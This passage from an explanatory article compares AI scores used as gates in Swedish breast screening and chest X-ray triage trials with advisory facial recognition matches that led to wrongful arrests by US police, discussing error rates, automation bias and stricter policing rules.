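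Researchers can separate a gate's effect from the effect of seeing a score by hiding the score. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the risk score exceeded a preset threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. But because the gate could only add a check, the result doesn't show that a score can safely remove one.

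Other hospitals can't simply copy MASAI's threshold, because it came from one program, one type of X-ray machine and one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. A British test of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, began with 115,973 past mammograms and then ran the system at 12 sites without affecting care. The new images were different enough that the threshold needed recalibration. This matters in Sweden too, where many regions have started introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

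### X-rays that no doctor would read

Some researchers want to let AI report the most clearly normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. They have tested this by comparing the AI's answers with doctors', without letting the AI release any patient's result.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested an AI on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three specialists decided which images were abnormal. The AI, which called an image normal only when its confidence was high, caught 99.1% of the abnormal ones. Hospital radiologists had caught 72.3% in their original reports. The gap was narrower for critical abnormalities, 99.8% against 93.5%, so part of the overall gap may come from radiologists leaving trivial findings out of their reports.

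The AI would have correctly released 120 normal images, or 7.8% of all the X-rays, and wrongly released ten abnormal ones, one of them critical. It caught 99.1% of abnormal images, but 7.7% of the images it released were abnormal. A hospital deciding whether to stop reading the released images needs the 7.7% figure. It was that high because the hospitals had many more abnormal X-rays than normal ones and the AI released so few images.

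A second Danish study, which RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes, tried several thresholds on 1,961 patients. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers for the strictest and most lenient:

| Share of abnormal images caught | Normal images released | Abnormal images released | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% |
| 98% | 385 | 25 | 21% |

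Relaxing the threshold more than doubled coverage but produced about 25 times as many mistakes. Even so, the AI had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. When the researchers then set the AI to miss as many abnormal images as the radiologists had, its misses were more serious on average. Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account, which the AI does not do. If so, matching the human error rate would not be enough for an AI gate, because its errors would do more harm.

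The largest of these tests was a British "silent trial", in which an AI ran in the background for 12 months at five NHS hospital sites. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Radiologists had reported abnormalities in roughly 750 of those. After setting aside 412 cases in which software had mislabelled a radiologist's report, experts identified 31 clinically significant misses. Most involved subtle or overlapping lesions.

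Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, which is the 31 significant misses divided by all the X-rays, including the 80% that would have gone to a radiologist anyway. Among the images the AI called normal, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. By the usual cost rule, a radiologist should keep reading those images if the harm from a significant miss is more than 400 times the cost of a reading.

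The experts reviewed disagreements, so an abnormality that both the AI and the radiologist missed would have counted as normal. These shared misses matter less for deciding whether to remove the radiologist, who missed them too, but they matter a great deal to patients. In LungIMPACT, another British trial, patients whose lung cancer both the AI and the radiologist had missed waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*.

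LungIMPACT let AI affect care only by moving suspicious X-rays up the queue. Researchers switched the prioritisation on or off at random each day across five NHS trusts, and *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* covers 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not significant. Radiologists reported sooner, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, but the rest of the care pathway had not changed. Even an accurate score will not speed up a diagnosis if the delay is in a step the score does not affect.

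### Leads that became arrests

A facial recognition program compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. In St Louis, police policy warned officers that the results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes what happened there after two men beat a security guard on a train platform.

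A detective ran a blurry image of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, through a program that returned several names. One was Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. The guard had a brain injury and told police he remembered almost nothing. Shown six photographs, he put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. An officer then prompted him to imagine the two men in stocking caps, and he chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence against Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw it out and prosecutors dropped the charges.

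The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition and obtained sufficiently detailed records from 23. Fifteen of those had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". The 23 departments are not a random sample, and the records don't establish that everyone arrested this way was innocent.

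The newspaper also examined eight wrongful arrests. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) recounts that police had not checked the suspect's alibi in six of them. They had also failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored physical differences in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Seven of the eight people were Black. Federal tests in 2019 had found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, so an average error rate would have hidden much of the risk.

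In one of the eight cases, the program correctly identified the man in the bank's video as Jason Vernau, but he was cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque. A bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. A perfect source grade for the program would not have helped him, because the match showed only who was in the video, and police needed to know who had committed the fraud.

### Why a witness adds so little

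Police who did look for further evidence often put the match in a line-up for a witness. This is weak confirmation because the program has already searched a large database for people who look like the culprit. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. They work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the people arrested.

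Suppose, with invented error rates, that a program searches 250,000 photographs, about as many as St Louis holds, and returns one in every 100,000 innocent people. Each search would then return 2.5 innocent people on average. If the program also returned the culprit in 45% of searches, only 0.45 ÷ 2.95, or 15%, of the names returned across many searches would be correct. The table shows how different kinds of support would change that figure.

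| Further evidence | Culprits who have it | Innocent matches who have it | Chance the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 15% |
| A witness picks the suspect, who looks like the culprit | 60% | 40% | 21% |
| A witness picks the suspect, who does not especially look like the culprit | 60% | 10% | 52% |
| Phone records place the suspect at the scene | 90% | 1% | 94% |

The third row describes an ordinary line-up, in which police found the suspect by some means other than appearance. After a face search, which selects people by appearance, the same choice by the same witness is much weaker evidence. An officer's comparison of the two photographs is weaker evidence for the same reason.

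A facial recognition program returned a 93% similarity score for Robert Dillon, whom Florida police wrongly arrested in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A larger database will contain more innocent people with high scores.

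The warning attached to a match can also be lost when the match is passed on. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her. The investigator told two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the first county's investigation. Officers in those two counties couldn't discount the match because they didn't know the identification came from facial recognition. The result of a single search had begun to look like an earlier police finding, much as Curveball's story came to look better established after passing through several agencies.

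### Later cases and stricter rules

By June 2026, 15 wrongful arrests were publicly known, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU's list includes Angela Lipps but leaves out Vernau, whom the program identified correctly. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 and that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million.

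Detroit has made the most detailed changes. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the city's police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, and the department says it then wrote a policy with three independent sign-offs. If the sign-offs were in force by February 2023, they did not stop police from arresting Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and visibly different from the suspect.

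Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a match or a line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent evidence before holding the line-up. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that the city must audit its past cases and that a court can enforce the terms for four years. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, searches have since fallen considerably, and the department credits the stricter rules.

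Indiana adopted a similar rule in July 2025. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) forbids a line-up unless police have some evidence besides the match. But it covers only line-ups, so an officer who skips the witness and compares the photographs personally, as the Maryland detectives did, would not break it.

Courts may fill the gap. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable. The Washington Post had earlier found four arrests in Florence without independent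 corroboration, and Osorio's may be one of them. According to his complaint, however, the department's policy treats face recognition matches only as leads.

New Jersey is moving more slowly. A committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of facial recognition matches in arrest warrants. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) describes another bill that would first have the attorney general study how police use the technology and how accurate it is.

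### Whether seeing a score makes people rely on it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The police cases look like examples, but we can't tell from them how much the software changed officers' minds, because weak line-ups and unchecked alibis also occur without it. More than a quarter of the exonerations recorded in the United States since 1989 involved a mistaken witness.

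A 2012 experiment with fingerprint examiners, described by the Washington Post, is better evidence. A computer listed possible matches, and researchers tested how their order affected the examiners' decisions. Examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match when the print appeared near the top of the list. Ranking is a simple way to display confidence, and it influenced specialists whose job was to compare the prints themselves.

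MASAI's designers tried to use this influence. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. False alarms stayed at about 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists were instructed to recall all the women the program placed at extra high risk, except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189 of the 490. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

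These figures don't show whether low scores made radiologists less careful. The rate of interval cancers suggests that any such effect was small or that the other changes made up for it. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance as radiologists get used to the system.

To measure the effect of a score's value, researchers would have to show some radiologists the real score, some a random score and some no score on the same images, much as Zhao and colleagues did with AI agents. Without that comparison, a hospital cannot tell whether its radiologists are using the information in a score or just responding to being shown one.

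### What could explain the difference

| | Swedish breast screening | American face searches |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the rule | Worklist software | Officers and supervisors, with courts able to step in |
| Error rate | Measured for each range of scores | Unknown for the images police use |
| Feedback | Biopsies and a cancer registry | Few records, and little disclosure |
| What the AI had to do | Sort women by risk | Find one person among hundreds of thousands |
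| What followed a bad score or match | One radiologist still looked | Police could arrest an innocent person |

The most obvious explanation is that the rule was enforced in Sweden. Radiologists there did not have to remember to request a second reader for a score of 10, whereas an American detective could read the warning and carry on. Police do face one binding check when they need a warrant, which a judge must approve, but a check may not stop much if it relies on information from the person seeking approval. The judge in Osorio's case found good reason to think that a full account of how the detective identified him would have stopped the warrant. Dillon alleges in his lawsuit that police left out evidence that he had been nowhere near the restaurant.

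Known error rates probably helped too. The Swedish researchers could set the boundary at a score of 10 because earlier studies had found that 87–90% of screen-detected cancers scored above it. Facial recognition is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but nobody has independently tested it on poor surveillance images with an officer picking from the results. A police department that wanted a binding threshold would therefore have no figures to base it on.

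The Swedish team could spot problems during the trial because they monitored recall rates throughout, and they could have stopped it if the AI group's cancer detection had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women. Most American police departments, by contrast, don't have to report their use of facial recognition. If charges against an innocent person are dismissed, whoever ran the search may never find out, so the department can make the same mistake again.

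The task may matter more than any of these. More than 99% of the women in MASAI had no cancer, so a low score agreed with what was already very likely. A face match singles out someone who was very unlikely to be the culprit before the search, and such matches would have been harder to grade correctly even with a binding gate and a well-measured error rate. The MASAI gate also decided only whether to add a second check, so its mistakes were less likely to cause harm.

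We can't use these cases to tell the explanations apart, because Sweden had all the advantages and American policing had none of them. MASAI also followed every woman assigned to it, including those for whom the AI made no difference, whereas the known police cases are ones in which something went wrong and a lawyer or journalist found out. Nobody knows how many searches there were, so the 15 known wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate.

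The advisory rule has sometimes been enough. Federal investigators used facial recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but they also gathered phone locations and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. Those investigators had far more resources than a local detective with a fraud case, which is another difference unrelated to gates.

A fairer test would stay within policing and change only the rule for releasing names. A department could have its software withhold the names from a random half of its searches until an officer entered evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face. It could then compare how many charges collapsed in each half. Somebody would have to check the entries, because an officer could type "witness identification" into the box and get the name anyway.
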